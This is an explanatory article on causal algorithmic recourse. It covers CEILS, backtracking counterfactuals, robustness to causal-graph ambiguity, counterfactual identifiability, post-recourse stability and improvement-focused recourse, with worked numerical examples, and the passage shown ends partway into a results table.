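Karimi and colleagues' problem needs a purpose-built search. *Counterfactual Explanations as Interventions in Latent Space* (Crupi, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2021) presents CEILS, a method that uses existing generators instead. CEILS starts from a causal graph and fits a regression that predicts each feature from its causes. The residual, the difference between a person's actual and predicted values, serves as that person's noise term for the feature. CEILS then runs an ordinary generator on the noise terms instead of the features, and uses the fitted equations to convert the result back into features.

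For the applicant with a salary of $75,000, the noise terms are 75,000 for salary, which has no causes in the graph, and 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500 for the balance. Written in noise terms, the bank's total is

u₁ + 5 × (0.3u₁ + u₂) = 2.5u₁ + 5u₂

The generator now gives salary a weight of 2.5 instead of 1, so it finds, without any causal reasoning of its own, that a $10,000 raise is enough. Distance now measures changes in the noise terms, so the $3,000 that the raise adds to her balance does not count towards it. Changing a noise term is an additive intervention. Holding one fixed prevents direct changes to its feature, such as a credit score, but the feature still changes when its causes do.

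Running the generator on the features as usual and working out the necessary actions afterwards can fail, as Crupi and colleagues explain. Suppose A raises B, and the generator proposes a higher A with B unchanged. A person must then raise A and also lower B to cancel the increase. If she can only raise B, she cannot reach the proposed inputs, and a generator run this way cannot exclude them.

In one of their simulated examples, the older approach gives advice in the wrong direction. X₂ equals X₁ plus noise, and the outcome is positive if 3X₂ − X₁ plus noise is above the median. Nobody can act on X₂ directly. With X₂ fixed, lowering X₁ raises the score, so the older approach recommended that one person reduce X₁ from −1.10 to −1.36. But X₂ falls along with X₁, so the score would drop by about 0.53. CEILS recommended raising X₁ to −1.00, which increases the score because X₂ rises too.

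Crupi and colleagues compared CEILS with the same generator used on its own. The table shows how often each found a counterfactual that changed the prediction.

| Data | Generator alone | With CEILS |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, X₂ not directly changeable | 63% | 99.5% |
| Bank loans, credit rating directly changeable | 100% | 100% |
| Bank loans, credit rating not directly changeable | 22% | 82% |
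| German credit | 70% | 77% |
| Protein levels in immune cells | 37.5% | 22.5% |

The gain is large when an important feature can change only through its causes. In the German credit data, the recommended actions take about the same effort with either method, probably because the links between the features are weak. In the protein data, CEILS found fewer counterfactuals than the generator alone, but none of the generator's were feasible.

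All of CEILS's recommendations scored as feasible, but this is weak evidence that people could follow them, because the method holds fixed the noise terms that people cannot change and the test checks whether those terms stayed fixed. If the causal graph is wrong, a recommendation can score as feasible and still be impossible. For example, CEILS recommended that one loan applicant have been a customer of the bank for longer, with no change in age. Crupi and colleagues admit that this is impossible and that their graph should have treated the length of the relationship differently.

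### Does a degree make someone older?

The same problem with time underlies a disagreement about what a causal model should require. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) argue that an explanation is infeasible if it gives a person a master's degree but leaves her age unchanged. Because studying takes years, they draw an arrow from education to age and require age to rise with education.

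Smith objects that intervening on education cuts it off from its causes. If age is a cause of education, the intervention removes the arrow from age to education, and there is no reason for age to change.

The result of Smith's rule depends on the graph. If the arrow runs from age to education, an intervention on education leaves age unchanged. Mahajan and colleagues draw the arrow from education to age. An intervention keeps the arrows that lead out of the feature it sets, so in their graph age must rise. On this example, the two sides therefore disagree about the direction of an arrow, not about how interventions work.

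Neither arrow is right, because turning 43 doesn't give anyone a degree and getting a degree doesn't make anyone older. A 41-year-old who decides not to study will also be 43 in two years. The action is to spend two years studying, during which both her age and her education change. Karimi and colleagues mention actions of this kind, such as finding a better-paid job, which changes both a person's income and her length of employment.

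As advice, the recommendation should therefore list an age of 43, as Mahajan and colleagues want. But the degree does not cause the change in age. Suppose a model adds 10 points for a master's and subtracts 1 point for each year of age. After two years of study, her score would be 8 points higher than today. Without the degree, it would be 2 points lower than today, so the effect of the degree is 10 points.

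A counterfactual that explains a past decision can leave the applicant's age unchanged. "At 41 and with a master's, you would have been approved" could describe someone who earned the degree in her twenties.

The disagreement about interventions does matter for another of Mahajan and colleagues' examples, in which income affects rent and rent affects savings. They say they do not cut a changed feature off from its causes, because nobody can choose a rent regardless of her income. Smith's rule would allow an intervention that sets the rent above the income. Additive interventions can resolve the disagreement here, because income still affects rent but the applicant can also move to a cheaper flat. A separate constraint keeps the rent below her income.

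Mahajan and colleagues instead build the causal relationships into the distance. For a feature with known causes, they measure how far the new value is from what the structural equation predicts, on average, for someone with the new values of those causes, rather than from the person's old value. This ignores the person's noise term. The applicant with a salary of $75,000 has $2,500 more in her account than the equation predicts, so by this measure her own unchanged record is not the closest point to her. If her salary rises to $85,000, the distance is smallest at a balance of $25,500, when she would have $28,000. The bank would lend to her with $28,000 but not with $25,500. Comparing the new balance with $28,000, the value from Karimi and colleagues' formula, would correct this.

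Mahajan and colleagues tested their methods on census records by generating counterfactuals meant to change people's predicted income from low to high. An existing generator that stays close to real data satisfied their age and education rules only about 40% of the time. Their best method on these data did better, but its loss only penalised decreases in age and in education, without linking the two. For an unmarried 41-year-old blue-collar worker, it produced three counterfactuals that raised his age to between 45 and 47, one of them without changing his education. All three also gave him a white-collar job, a wife and a different race, which shows that a counterfactual can pass a test for one causal rule and still be impossible in other respects.

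### Keeping the laws and changing the past

Smith objects more generally that a counterfactual should change one thing and keep everything else the same, so if a changed feature has to stay consistent with its causes, the result is only a statement about association. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) precisely defines counterfactuals in which changed features stay consistent with their causes, and its main example shows that the result can be more than a statement about association.

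If background conditions and causal laws together determine everything that happens, then something could have been different only if a law had failed or the background conditions had differed. An intervention overrides a law, while a backtracking counterfactual changes the background conditions, which the causal model represents as noise terms.

Their example has three equations:

X = U₁, Y = X + U₂, Z = X + Y + U₃

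For one person, X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so her noise terms are 1, 1 and −1. What would Z have been if Y had been 3?

| How Y comes to be 3 | X | Z |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention: replace the equation for Y | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: only U₂ differs | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: only U₁ differs | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: U₁ and U₂ each differ by 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Among all people with Y = 3, the average Z is 4.5. This answer, based on association alone, differs from every row of the table because it leaves out this person's low value of U₃. Smith's objection therefore applies to methods that leave out the noise terms, such as Mahajan and colleagues' distance, but not to backtracking in general.

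Unlike interventions, backtracking has the weakness that the equations and the observed facts do not determine the answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues add a rule for how plausible each alternative background is, given the real one, usually favouring small changes. If the rule minimises the sum of squared changes in the noise terms, the answer here is 3.5. Data generally cannot show which rule is right, because each person has only one background.

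de Aguas and Jullum argue that letting every noise term vary is too permissive, since the answer may then involve changes that have nothing to do with the question. They have the analyst choose which terms may differ and hold the rest at their real values. In the loan example with α = 0.5, the applicant could ask what would have had to be different for the bank to approve her:

- If only the noise term for income may differ, she would have had an income of 2 and spending of 1.
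- If only the noise term for spending may differ, she would have had an income of 1 and spending of 0.
- If both may differ, the smallest squared change gives an income of 1.2 and spending of 0.2.

All three satisfy the bank's rule and both equations. If too few noise terms can differ, there may be no answer. For example, if α were 1 and only income's noise term could differ, no income would get her the loan.

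CEILS makes the same kind of calculation as backtracking, changing the noise terms and keeping the equations. But CEILS treats the change in a noise term as something the applicant will do, while backtracking treats it as a way her circumstances could have been different. The backtracking claim can be true even when the CEILS claim is useless to her, for example if the noise term for income mostly reflects the family she grew up in.

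De Aguas and Jullum use backtracking for diagnosis and interventions for questions about causes, and von Kügelgen and colleagues quote the philosopher Woodward in support of the same division. The applicant's question of what to do next is about causes, so it also calls for interventions. Psychologists have found that people switch between the two readings depending on context, so an applicant may take a statement about a different past as advice.

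### When the graph or the equations are uncertain

The methods described so far require a causal graph and, in most cases, equations. Soon after *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, von Kügelgen, Schölkopf and Valera relaxed the second requirement in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020). They assume that the graph is known but the equations are not, and offer two solutions.

One solution is to fit each equation with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a range of plausible curves instead of a single one. Each action then has a range of possible results for the applicant. The search keeps an action only if her average predicted score, minus a chosen multiple of its standard deviation, is above the threshold. This solution assumes that the noise in each equation is additive. The other solution drops that assumption and uses the action's average effect on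 similar people, so it does not predict what would happen to this particular applicant. Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable, because even a correct graph and unlimited data do not determine one person's counterfactual.

The graph may also be uncertain. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class, and tests of independence cannot distinguish between them. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a mortgage applicant. The data show that people with more savings have less debt, but not whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving.

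Whether an action works can depend on the direction of the arrow between savings and debt. Suppose the bank looks at savings minus debt, and the applicant needs to improve this figure by 3. If each unit she saves reduces her debt by half a unit, saving 2 more is enough, because her debt falls by 1. But if the arrow runs from debt to savings, saving 2 more leaves her debt unchanged, and the bank refuses the loan. The smallest sufficient change under this second graph is paying off 2 units of debt, which fails under the first graph because it leaves her savings unchanged. Saving 3 more works under both graphs, but it requires a change of 3 units instead of 2.

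Li and colleagues look for actions of this safer kind. They list every graph in the equivalence class, fit Gaussian processes to each one and search for the least demanding action that passes under all of them. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, suppose the applicant can change only one feature, the model uses only another, and the arrow between them could run either way. If the arrow points towards the feature she can change, changing it won't affect the prediction. Li and colleagues therefore also offer a weaker version that requires the action to pass under a chosen share of the graphs.

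They tested both versions on simulated people, for whom they could calculate whether the action would really have changed the decision. With three features in a linear model, the strict version found an action for 91% of people, and 99% of those actions worked. The task was much harder with chains of 20 features. The table gives the results for 1,000 people.

| Requirement | Actions found | Actions that worked |
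|---|---|---|
| Pass under all 20 graphs | 341 | 251 |
| Pass under at least 16 of the 20 | 436 | 184 |

The weaker requirement produced more advice, but a smaller share of it worked. It allows an action to fail under four of the 20 graphs, one of which may be the true graph. All 436 of its actions passed a second check against the fitted models, yet fewer than half worked, so passing such a check is poor evidence that an action will succeed. Even under the strict requirement, about a quarter of the actions failed, although the true graph was always among the 20. The equations, which Li and colleagues fitted to only 128 rows of data, were another source of error.

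On partly simulated loan data, the result depended mainly on whether applicants could increase their savings directly. When they could, the strict version found an action for 94% of them with four candidate graphs and 92% with eight. Otherwise, it found one for 20% with four graphs and 2% with eight. Accepting actions that passed in half of the eight graphs raised that 2% to 20% and increased the number of people whose action actually worked.

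Li and colleagues assume that there are no hidden confounders and that the correct equivalence class is known. In practice, an analyst would have to estimate the class from data, and a single missing or reversed arrow could exclude the true graph. An action could then pass the method's check under every graph in the class and still fail. The method also has to fit and check every graph, and the number of graphs can grow exponentially with the number of arrows whose direction is unknown.

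## Why a causal graph does not settle what would have happened to one person

With the true causal graph, unlimited data and the ability to run any experiment, an analyst can work out how often an action succeeds in a population. She may still be unable to say whether it would have succeeded for one particular person, because two sets of equations can produce identical data but imply different results for that person.

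### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Plečko and colleagues prove this with a pair of small models. To give their variables a meaning, let X be 1 for people who have taken a course in budgeting and 0 for everyone else. W is a credit score, and the bank lends if W is at least 1. Chance alone decides who takes the course. The noise term U follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The models differ only in the equation for W:

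- **Shift model:** W = X + U for everybody.
- **Flip model:** W = U for people without the course, and W = 1 − U for people with it.

Among people without the course, W equals U in both models. Among people with it, W is 1 + U in one model and 1 − U in the other. Because U is as likely to be positive as negative, 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution, with mean 1 and variance 1. Assigning the course at random produces the same two distributions, so no amount of observational or experimental data can distinguish the two models.

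A person who has not taken the course and has a score of 0.5 has a noise term of 0.5 in both models. If she had taken the course, her score would have been 1.5 in the shift model, and the bank would have lent to her. In the flip model, her score would have been 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the bank would have refused.

Pearl's three steps work in either model, but the data do not determine which equation to use in the last step. The graph does not determine it either, because both models have the same graph, X → W → decision.

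The ambiguity affects more than one unlucky applicant. In both models, the course raises the share of people who get a loan from 16% to 50%, but it does so in very different ways:

| What happens to a person | Shift model | Flip model |
|---|---|---|
| Gets the loan only with the course | 34% | 50% |
| Gets the loan only without the course | 0% | 16% |
| Gets the loan either way | 16% | 0% |
| Gets no loan either way | 50% | 34% |

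A randomised trial would find an average effect of 34 percentage points in either case, so it could not show whether the course harms nobody or harms everyone who would have got the loan without it.

One response is to use a group average instead of an individual estimate, as in the version of recourse that needs only a causal graph. König and colleagues describe these averages as less accurate than individual estimates. Here, the method would assign a 50% chance of success to everyone who has not taken the course. That is correct for the whole group, but only people whom the bank has refused need advice. Their chance is 41% in the shift model and 59% in the flip model, so the average is wrong for them in both.

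### Why the order of conditioning matters

A second example from Plečko and colleagues shows a mistake that is easy to make even when the equations are known. It has four yes-or-no features, each worth one point, and an applicant needs three points. Let V₁ be a degree and V₃ a professional licence. The features depend on each other as follows:

- V₁ and V₂ are each 1 with probability 1/2.
- V₃ = 1 if V₁ = 1 and U₃ = 1, so the licence requires both a degree and some aptitude, U₃.
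- V₄ = 1 if V₂ = 1 or U₄ = 1.

U₃ and U₄ are also 1 with probability 1/2. Suppose an applicant has none of the four features and is advised to get the degree and V₄. This gives her two points, so she will succeed only if she also gets the licence.

It is tempting to take the features she is not going to act on, V₂ = 0 and V₃ = 0, and ask how people with those values fare once they have the degree and V₄. In symbols, this is

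P(success | do(V₁ = 1, V₄ = 1), V₂ = 0, V₃ = 0) = 0.

The answer is 0 because the condition V₃ = 0 now applies after the action. It selects people who have a degree but still no licence, and who therefore lack the aptitude. But the applicant had no licence when she had no degree, and nobody can have a licence without a degree, so her record is no evidence about her aptitude. In the counterfactual calculation, we condition on her record before applying the action. The probability that U₃ = 1 stays at 1/2, so her chance of success is also 1/2.

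An ordinary counterfactual explanation contains the same mistake as the tempting formula. It changes V₁ and V₄ but leaves V₃ at 0, and the model's output for her is still a refusal.

If there are no hidden confounders, the data determine her chance of success in this example, which is the share of people with degrees who have a licence. The budgeting example is harder because the applicant's score without the course determines her noise term exactly, but we don't know how that noise would have affected her score if she had taken the course.

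### Assumptions that restore an answer

To answer that question, an analyst has to assume something about how the noise works. Beretta (2026) points out in *Towards Realistic Models of Change* that each step up Pearl's hierarchy requires stronger assumptions, many of which nobody can test directly. The assumptions in the table differ in how far data can count against them. "Data" here includes experiments, but not repeated observations of the same person.

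| Assumption | What it asserts | Can data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Additive noise | A person's noise adds the same amount whatever the values of the causes | Yes, if the distribution changes shape or spread when the causes change |
| Monotonicity in the noise | People keep their rank when the causes change | No, for a single continuous variable |
| Monotonicity in the treatment | The treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse | Yes, if it makes the average outcome worse |
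| A chosen copula | Ranks with and without the treatment are linked to a stated degree | No |

With additive noise, W = g(X) + U for some function g. *CAFE* (2026), which presents a method for predicting counterfactuals, explains why this assumption is enough to determine the counterfactual when the graph is known. Two additive models that fit the same data can differ only by a constant, which one counts as part of g and the other as part of U. The counterfactual score is g(1) + (0.5 − g(0)), so the constant cancels and the result is 1.5, as in the shift model. But a test of additive noise can only refute the assumption, not confirm it. Data from the flip model would pass any such test, because the scores have the same shape and spread with and without the course.

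Monotonicity in the noise is a weaker assumption because it allows the spread to change. It requires only that increasing the noise always raises the outcome, or always lowers it. The applicant's score of 0.5 puts her at the 69th percentile of people without the course. If she keeps that rank, she moves to the 69th percentile of people with the course, which is again 1.5. The flip model would move her to the 31st percentile. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that two models can use different noise values for a person and still agree on her counterfactual, as long as they give her the same rank.

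Data of this kind cannot refute the assumption, because an analyst can always write an equation that preserves ranks and reproduces the observed distributions. Analysts have to judge whether the assumption is plausible from their knowledge of the subject. For example, a course that mainly helps people who are bad with money may well change who ranks above whom.

For yes-or-no outcomes, ranks are too coarse to determine what would have happened to one person, and monotonicity usually means that the treatment never does harm. Suppose that in a randomised trial, 40% of students pass an exam without going to office hours and 70% pass if they go. One student went and passed. The trial implies that between 10% and 40% of all students would pass either way. Dividing by the 70% who pass if they go puts her chance of passing anyway between 14% and 57%. If office hours never make anyone fail, all of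 the 40% who pass without them also pass with them, and her chance is 57%. It is 14% if 30% of students would pass only if they stayed away.

*Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records* (2026) extends this result to chains of yes-or-no variables. If a person's exposure and everything it affects are recorded as "yes", monotonicity again puts the chance that the outcome would have happened anyway at its maximum, so the exposure gets as little credit or blame as the data allow. A pass rate that fell with attendance would refute monotonicity, but a rise does not confirm it, because 30% of students might still do better by staying away.

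### When do two models count as the same?

An analyst does not need to recover the true noise values to answer counterfactual questions. Chen and Du (2025), in *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability*, call two causal models exogenously isomorphic if, for each noise term, a single one-to-one relabelling turns the noise of one model into the noise of the other. The relabelled noise must have the same distribution as the other model's noise and must produce the same values in every equation, whatever the values of the causes. Chen and Du prove that two such models agree on every counterfactual question.

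The shift and flip models fail this test because no single relabelling of U makes them match both for people who took the course and for people who did not. The models match for people who did not take the course only if each value of U keeps its label, and for people who did only if U becomes −U.

Chen and Du then show which assumptions guarantee agreement. They assume that the analyst knows a causal order of the variables, that the noise terms are independent, that each equation is monotone in its noise, always in the same direction, and that the density of the data is positive everywhere. Under these assumptions, the distribution of the data determines every counterfactual. Equations with additive noise are a special case of monotone equations.

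They also fitted neural networks to data from 50 random causal models with three to eight variables. One of their four designs had an average error of 0.46 in its counterfactual predictions. The error rose to 0.79 when they reversed the causal order, to 0.67 when they dropped the monotone structure, and to 0.53 when they let the noise terms depend on each other. All the causal models were built to be monotone, so the experiment shows how much the error grows when a true assumption is ignored. It is not evidence that monotonicity holds for incomes or exam results.

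Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, try to do without monotonicity. They work on robotics, where the same small disturbance can push an object in opposite directions depending on how the robot touches it. They first show that counterfactuals may not be identifiable even if each equation is invertible, meaning that the noise can be worked out from the data. Their counterexample compares Y = U with Y = U × (the sign of X), which has the same kind of reversal as the flip model. For someone with X = 1 and Y = y, changing X to −1 leaves Y at y in the first model but changes it to −y in the second.

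One proposed replacement for monotonicity applies to all invertible models that fit the data and share the causal order. The relabelling of noise between any two of these models must not depend on the values of the causes. Hardly any model can satisfy this condition as literally stated. For any equation with continuous noise and at least one earlier variable, one can build a rival that fits the data equally well but reverses people's ranks for some values of that variable. The condition is useful only if something else has already excluded such rivals.

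In their simulations where the effect of the noise reversed at a threshold, a method that assumed monotonicity had a mean squared error of 0.73, while their method had 0.16. A monotone model could have fitted the same observations perfectly, so the improvement must come at least partly from other choices in the method's design, which could be wrong in another application.

### Predictors for which the problem does not arise

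A developer can avoid making assumptions about the noise by choosing a predictor for which those assumptions do not matter. *From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) calls a class of models causally interpretable for a question if any two models in the class that agree on the observational data also give the same answer to that question. Its questions are about the prediction after a change in the world, such as whether a program would still rate a face as attractive if the person in the photo had not smiled.

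An analyst can run the program on any photo, but she doesn't know what a person's photo would have looked like if their face had been different. Hwang and colleagues give an example with two programs. One rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling. The other responds to the hidden cause of the smile, say a good mood that also shows in the eyes. In the data, people smile exactly when they are in a good mood, so the two programs' ratings match on every photo. If a cheerful person had kept a straight face, only the first program's rating would have changed. Hwang and colleagues prove that programs that work directly from pixels are never causally interpretable for questions of this kind, because changing any feature of the face changes the photo.

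Predictors that use a list of named features can do better. By the main theorem, such a predictor is causally interpretable for a change in a set of features W if and only if no input outside W is a consequence of anything in W. Smiling raises the cheekbones, so a predictor that uses smiling and gender is causally interpretable for a change in smiling, but one that also uses cheekbones is not. To check this condition, the developer needs to know only the consequences of W, not the whole causal graph.

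By the same rule, a loan model that uses income and spending fails for a question about income, because income affects spending. It passes for a question about spending alone. When a model passes, an ordinary counterfactual explanation correctly describes the decision that would follow a real change, but not whether the person would repay.

The "only if" part holds when the analyst knows only the graph and the data. If she can also justify assuming that the noise is additive, she can calculate the new spending and answer the question about income.

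Leaving consequences out of a predictor's inputs usually makes it less accurate. Hwang and colleagues prove that adding inputs can only reduce the number of questions a predictor can be used to answer, and that for any list of questions there is one largest set of inputs that allows all of them to be answered. They tested this on images of coloured digits with a bar at the top, where the digit affected the bar. The predictor that used digit, colour and bar was the most accurate, but estimates of how its output would change with a different digit were far from the truth. The predictor that used only digit and colour was somewhat less accurate, but the estimates for it were correct.

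### The second attempt is not a counterfactual

So far, the question has been what would have happened to a person at the time, with her noise terms unchanged. But someone who follows advice acts later, when other things have changed too. König and colleagues note that researchers usually assume the noise is the same before and after recourse, though it is sometimes more realistic to assume that it changes.

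Plečko and colleagues build their account of recourse around such changes. Their example is a student who fails an exam, hears that she should go to office hours, and takes the exam again two weeks later. She brings the same ability to the second attempt, but not the same sleep or stress. Her score is

score = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 if she goes to office hours and 0 if not. The other three terms have independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1, and the pass mark is 1.

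Suppose she did not go to office hours and scored 0. If she had gone, with everything else the same, she would certainly have scored 1 and passed. A resit is different because her ability stays the same while sleep and stress take new values. Her first score tells us that the three noise terms added up to 0, but not the value of each. Given this, her resit score after going to office hours has mean 1 and variance 10/3, so her chance of passing is only 50%.

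She could also pass without taking the advice. If she skips office hours again, her new score has mean 0 and the same variance, so she has a 29% chance of passing. Office hours therefore raise her chance by 21 percentage points, to 50%. Someone who knew only that half of such students passed after following the advice would overestimate its effect.

Her chance of passing also depends on things her record does not show. Suppose her ability is 1, well above average, and she scored 0 because of a bad fortnight, with stress at 1 and sleep at −1. Then her new score has mean 1 + 2 = 3 and variance 2, and she passes with probability 92%. (Plečko and colleagues give 76%, because they count her ability once instead of twice; 76% is her chance if she resits without going to office hours.) The university cannot see her ability, so its best estimate from her record is 50%.

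### Post-recourse stability

To predict second attempts from ordinary records, Plečko and colleagues assume what they call post-recourse stability. It has three parts:

- The noise terms of features that the action does not affect stay the same.
- For features that the action does affect, the lasting part of the noise, such as ability, stays the same.
- The temporary part, such as sleep and stress, takes new values from the same distribution as before, given the lasting part.

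The assumption fails if people are more nervous the second time. For example, if average stress rises by 1 and average sleep falls by 1, the student's chance of passing after office hours drops from 50% to 14%. The assumption also fails if people get better at a test just by repeating it. The requirement that unaffected features keep their noise can fail too, because an applicant's savings may change between two loan applications for reasons unrelated to the advice.

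Under post-recourse stability, the existing records show how scores will be distributed among people who have taken the action, but not where a particular person will fall in that distribution. Plečko and colleagues model this with Frank's copula, a type of copula, which is a function that describes how ranks in one distribution relate to ranks in another. They set the strength of the relationship with Kendall's τ. If τ is 1, everyone keeps the same rank. If it is 0, the old rank does not help predict the new one. If it is negative, people who ranked high before tend to rank low afterwards.

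The algorithm predicts an applicant's features after an action as follows:

1. For each feature, estimate its distribution among people with the same values of its causes.
2. Find the applicant's rank in the distribution that matches her present causes.
3. Draw a new rank at random from the copula, given the old one.
4. Convert the new rank into a value, using the distribution that matches her causes after the action.
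5. Do this for every feature that the action affects, in causal order, and run the bank's model on the result.

Repeating the last three steps many times estimates her chance of success. The analyst has to supply τ because ordinary records contain no information about it. In the budgeting example, τ = 1 gives the shift model's answer and τ = −1 gives the flip model's.

Plečko and colleagues tried the algorithm on the records of 10,459 people who had applied for credit secured on their homes. They assumed a causal graph over the ten features that mattered most to a random forest. For refused applicants who had kept up payments on fewer than 70% of their credit accounts and were using more than 50% of their credit limit, they simulated raising the first figure to 85% and cutting the second to 20%. They drew 100 possible results for each applicant with τ at 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The predictions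 spread out more as τ fell, and the chance of crossing the bank's threshold depended on τ. A bank could report the range of these chances, but it could not use these records to choose a value within that range.

### Learning from people who tried again

A bank that observes the same people before and after they follow its advice can estimate τ. It works out each person's rank on both occasions and picks the value of τ that makes the observed pairs of ranks most likely. In the budgeting example, this would distinguish the two models if the noise lasted, because people who started at 0.5 would score 1.5 after the course under one model and 0.5 under the other. Before-and-after data come close to showing both potential outcomes for one person, but only when nothing else about her has changed.

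When other things have changed, τ may be low either because people's circumstances shifted between the attempts or because the action itself changed their rank order. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, so they do not show what would have happened the first time. They do help predict the second attempt, which is what an applicant who wants advice needs to know.

Such data also come from a selected group, since only people with an unfavourable decision have a reason to act. Plečko and colleagues allow for this by modelling the new rank given the old one, so the old ranks need not be typical. They also allow recorded features to affect whether a person follows the advice, but they do not cover unrecorded influences such as motivation, which seem likely to matter in practice.

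Their goodness-of-fit test checks whether Frank's copula suits the data. It measures the gap between the observed pairs of ranks and the pairs the fitted copula would produce, then simulates many datasets from that copula to see how large a gap chance alone would create. They tried the test on applicants simulated from equations fitted to the credit data, with 5,000 ordinary records and 500 before-and-after records in each of 100 runs. In one version, the ranks followed Frank's copula with τ = 2/3, so two people kept their order five times out of six. The p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when the ranks follow that copula. In the other version, everyone's rank rose by a random amount, and most p-values were close to 0.

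A low p-value may mean that the ranks follow a different copula, that post-recourse stability failed, or that the graph left out a confounder, but it does not show which. Even the exam example would fail the test with enough data, because its scores follow a joint normal distribution, which links ranks slightly differently from Frank's copula.

If stability fails, Plečko and colleagues drop the copula and predict each new value directly from the old value, the old causes and the new causes. In a linear model with normal noise of variance σ², using the old value reduces the variance of the prediction error from σ² to about (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's noise before and after. In the exam example, σ² is 6 and ρ is 2/3, which gives the error variance of 10/3 from earlier.

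Plečko and colleagues trained this method on 10,000 records, with follow-up data for everyone the model had refused, then tested it on 50 simulated applicants from the version in which everyone's rank rose. Its predictions were closer to the true distribution than those of a method that ignored people's old values. The copula method did worst because its assumptions were false. In all these tests, the follow-up data came from the researchers' own equations, so it remains unknown how strongly the ranks of real loan applicants persist from one application to the next.

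## Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

The recourse methods described so far, including those that use a causal model, are designed to get the bank's model to approve the applicant, not to make her more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, by König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, distinguishes acceptance, a favourable prediction (ŷ = 1), from improvement, a favourable real outcome (y = 1). An action that brings acceptance without improvement is gaming.

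### Treating the symptoms

Their main example is a hospital that uses a model to decide which visitors may enter without a test certificate. Let V be 1 for visitors who have had a Covid vaccine, Y be 1 for those free of Covid, and S be 1 for those without symptoms. Half of the visitors have had the vaccine. Y equals V except in a random 9% of cases, and S equals Y except in a random 5%. (The numbers are invented and extreme, since 91% of unvaccinated visitors have Covid.)

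A logistic regression fitted to 2,000 simulated visitors gives the score

3.7V + 5.1S − 4.3

and the hospital admits anyone who scores above 0. In practice, it admits everyone without symptoms and nobody with them, whether or not they have had the vaccine. Getting the vaccine costs a visitor 0.5 units of effort, while hiding the symptoms, for instance with cough drops, costs 0.1.

A counterfactual explanation therefore tells a refused visitor that she would have been let in without symptoms. Causal recourse gives the same advice, because although it accounts for a vaccine preventing symptoms, it still recommends the easier action, which is taking cough drops. The advice is correct about the model, but 95% of the refused visitors have Covid, and cough drops do not cure it. If they all follow the advice, the hospital lets them all in, and the accuracy of its decisions about them falls from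 95% to 5%.

The model is well made. Symptoms alone predict infection with 95% accuracy, and vaccination alone with 91%. Effects of an outcome are often better predictors than its causes because they also reflect the noise in the outcome. Vaccination status does not distinguish the vaccinated visitors who caught Covid from those who didn't, but symptoms usually do. Effects can also be easy to change, since hiding a cough takes less effort than avoiding an infection. A search for the easiest way to change an accurate model's output will therefore often select an effect, as it did in the linear case with a credit score recorded after the loan.

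### Aiming at the outcome

Improvement-focused recourse keeps the hospital's model and changes the advice. It looks for the cheapest action a that gives a person with features x a sufficient chance of a good outcome:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to γ(a) ≥ target

Here γ(a) is the probability of improvement, and the user chooses the target, such as 95%. Only causes of Y can raise γ(a), so the search can ignore all other features. There are two versions:

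- **Individual:** γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x). This requires a full structural causal model.
- **Subpopulation:** γ(a) = P(Y = 1 after the action | do(a), x_G), where x_G contains only the features that the action does not affect. This requires the causal graph and no hidden confounders.

The individual version uses Pearl's three steps, but Y is unknown when the hospital gives its advice. The method therefore infers the noise once for Y = 1 and once for Y = 0, and weights each result by the predicted probability of that value of Y.

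An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms has a 99.5% chance of having Covid. In these equations, changing V always reverses Y, so the individual version gives her a 99.5% chance of being free of Covid if she has the vaccine. The subpopulation version cannot use her symptoms, because the vaccine affects them. It has no other features, so it gives her the average for all vaccinated people, 91%.

The higher figure depends on these equations, which imply that the vaccine would infect the few people who avoid Covid without it. If the vaccine never infects anyone (monotonicity), her chance is about 90% on the same data.

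### From improvement to acceptance

The visitor also wants the hospital to let her in. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* shows that a high chance of improvement can guarantee a high chance of acceptance. Suppose the hospital admits people whose predicted probability is above t, and that the predictions for people who have taken the action are right on average, so that their mean is γ. If η is the share whom the hospital admits, their predictions are at most 1 and everyone else's are at most t. So γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, which gives

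η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% are accepted. If a bank requires an 80% chance of repayment (t = 0.8), the guaranteed minimum falls to 75%, and lowering γ to 0.8 as well would reduce it to zero.

For the subpopulation version, the ordinary model's predictions are right on average if the model is exact, there are no hidden confounders and overlap holds. Hiding a symptom breaks the relationship between the features and the outcome, but changing a cause does not.

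The individual version uses information that the ordinary model lacks. Suppose X₁ affects Y and Y affects X₂. Each step adds 1 with probability 1/2, but X₂ cannot exceed 2. Someone with X₁ = 0 and X₂ = 2 must have gained 1 at both steps, so if she raises X₁ to 1, Y will certainly be 2. A model that uses only her new record, X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 2, gives this a probability of 2/3. (The paper implies 1/2, but an X₂ of 2 is twice as likely when Y is 2 as when Y is 1.) König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup therefore propose a second predictor that also uses the person's old record, her action and the causal model. A bank would have to adopt this predictor for the individual guarantee to hold.

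### What the simulations found

The table compares counterfactual explanations with the individual version of improvement-focused recourse, at a target of 95%, in the four simulated settings from the earlier test. "Similar models" are other models of comparable accuracy fitted to the same kind of data.

| Setting | Method | Outcome improved | Accepted | Accepted by similar models | Average cost |
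|---|---|---|---|---|---|
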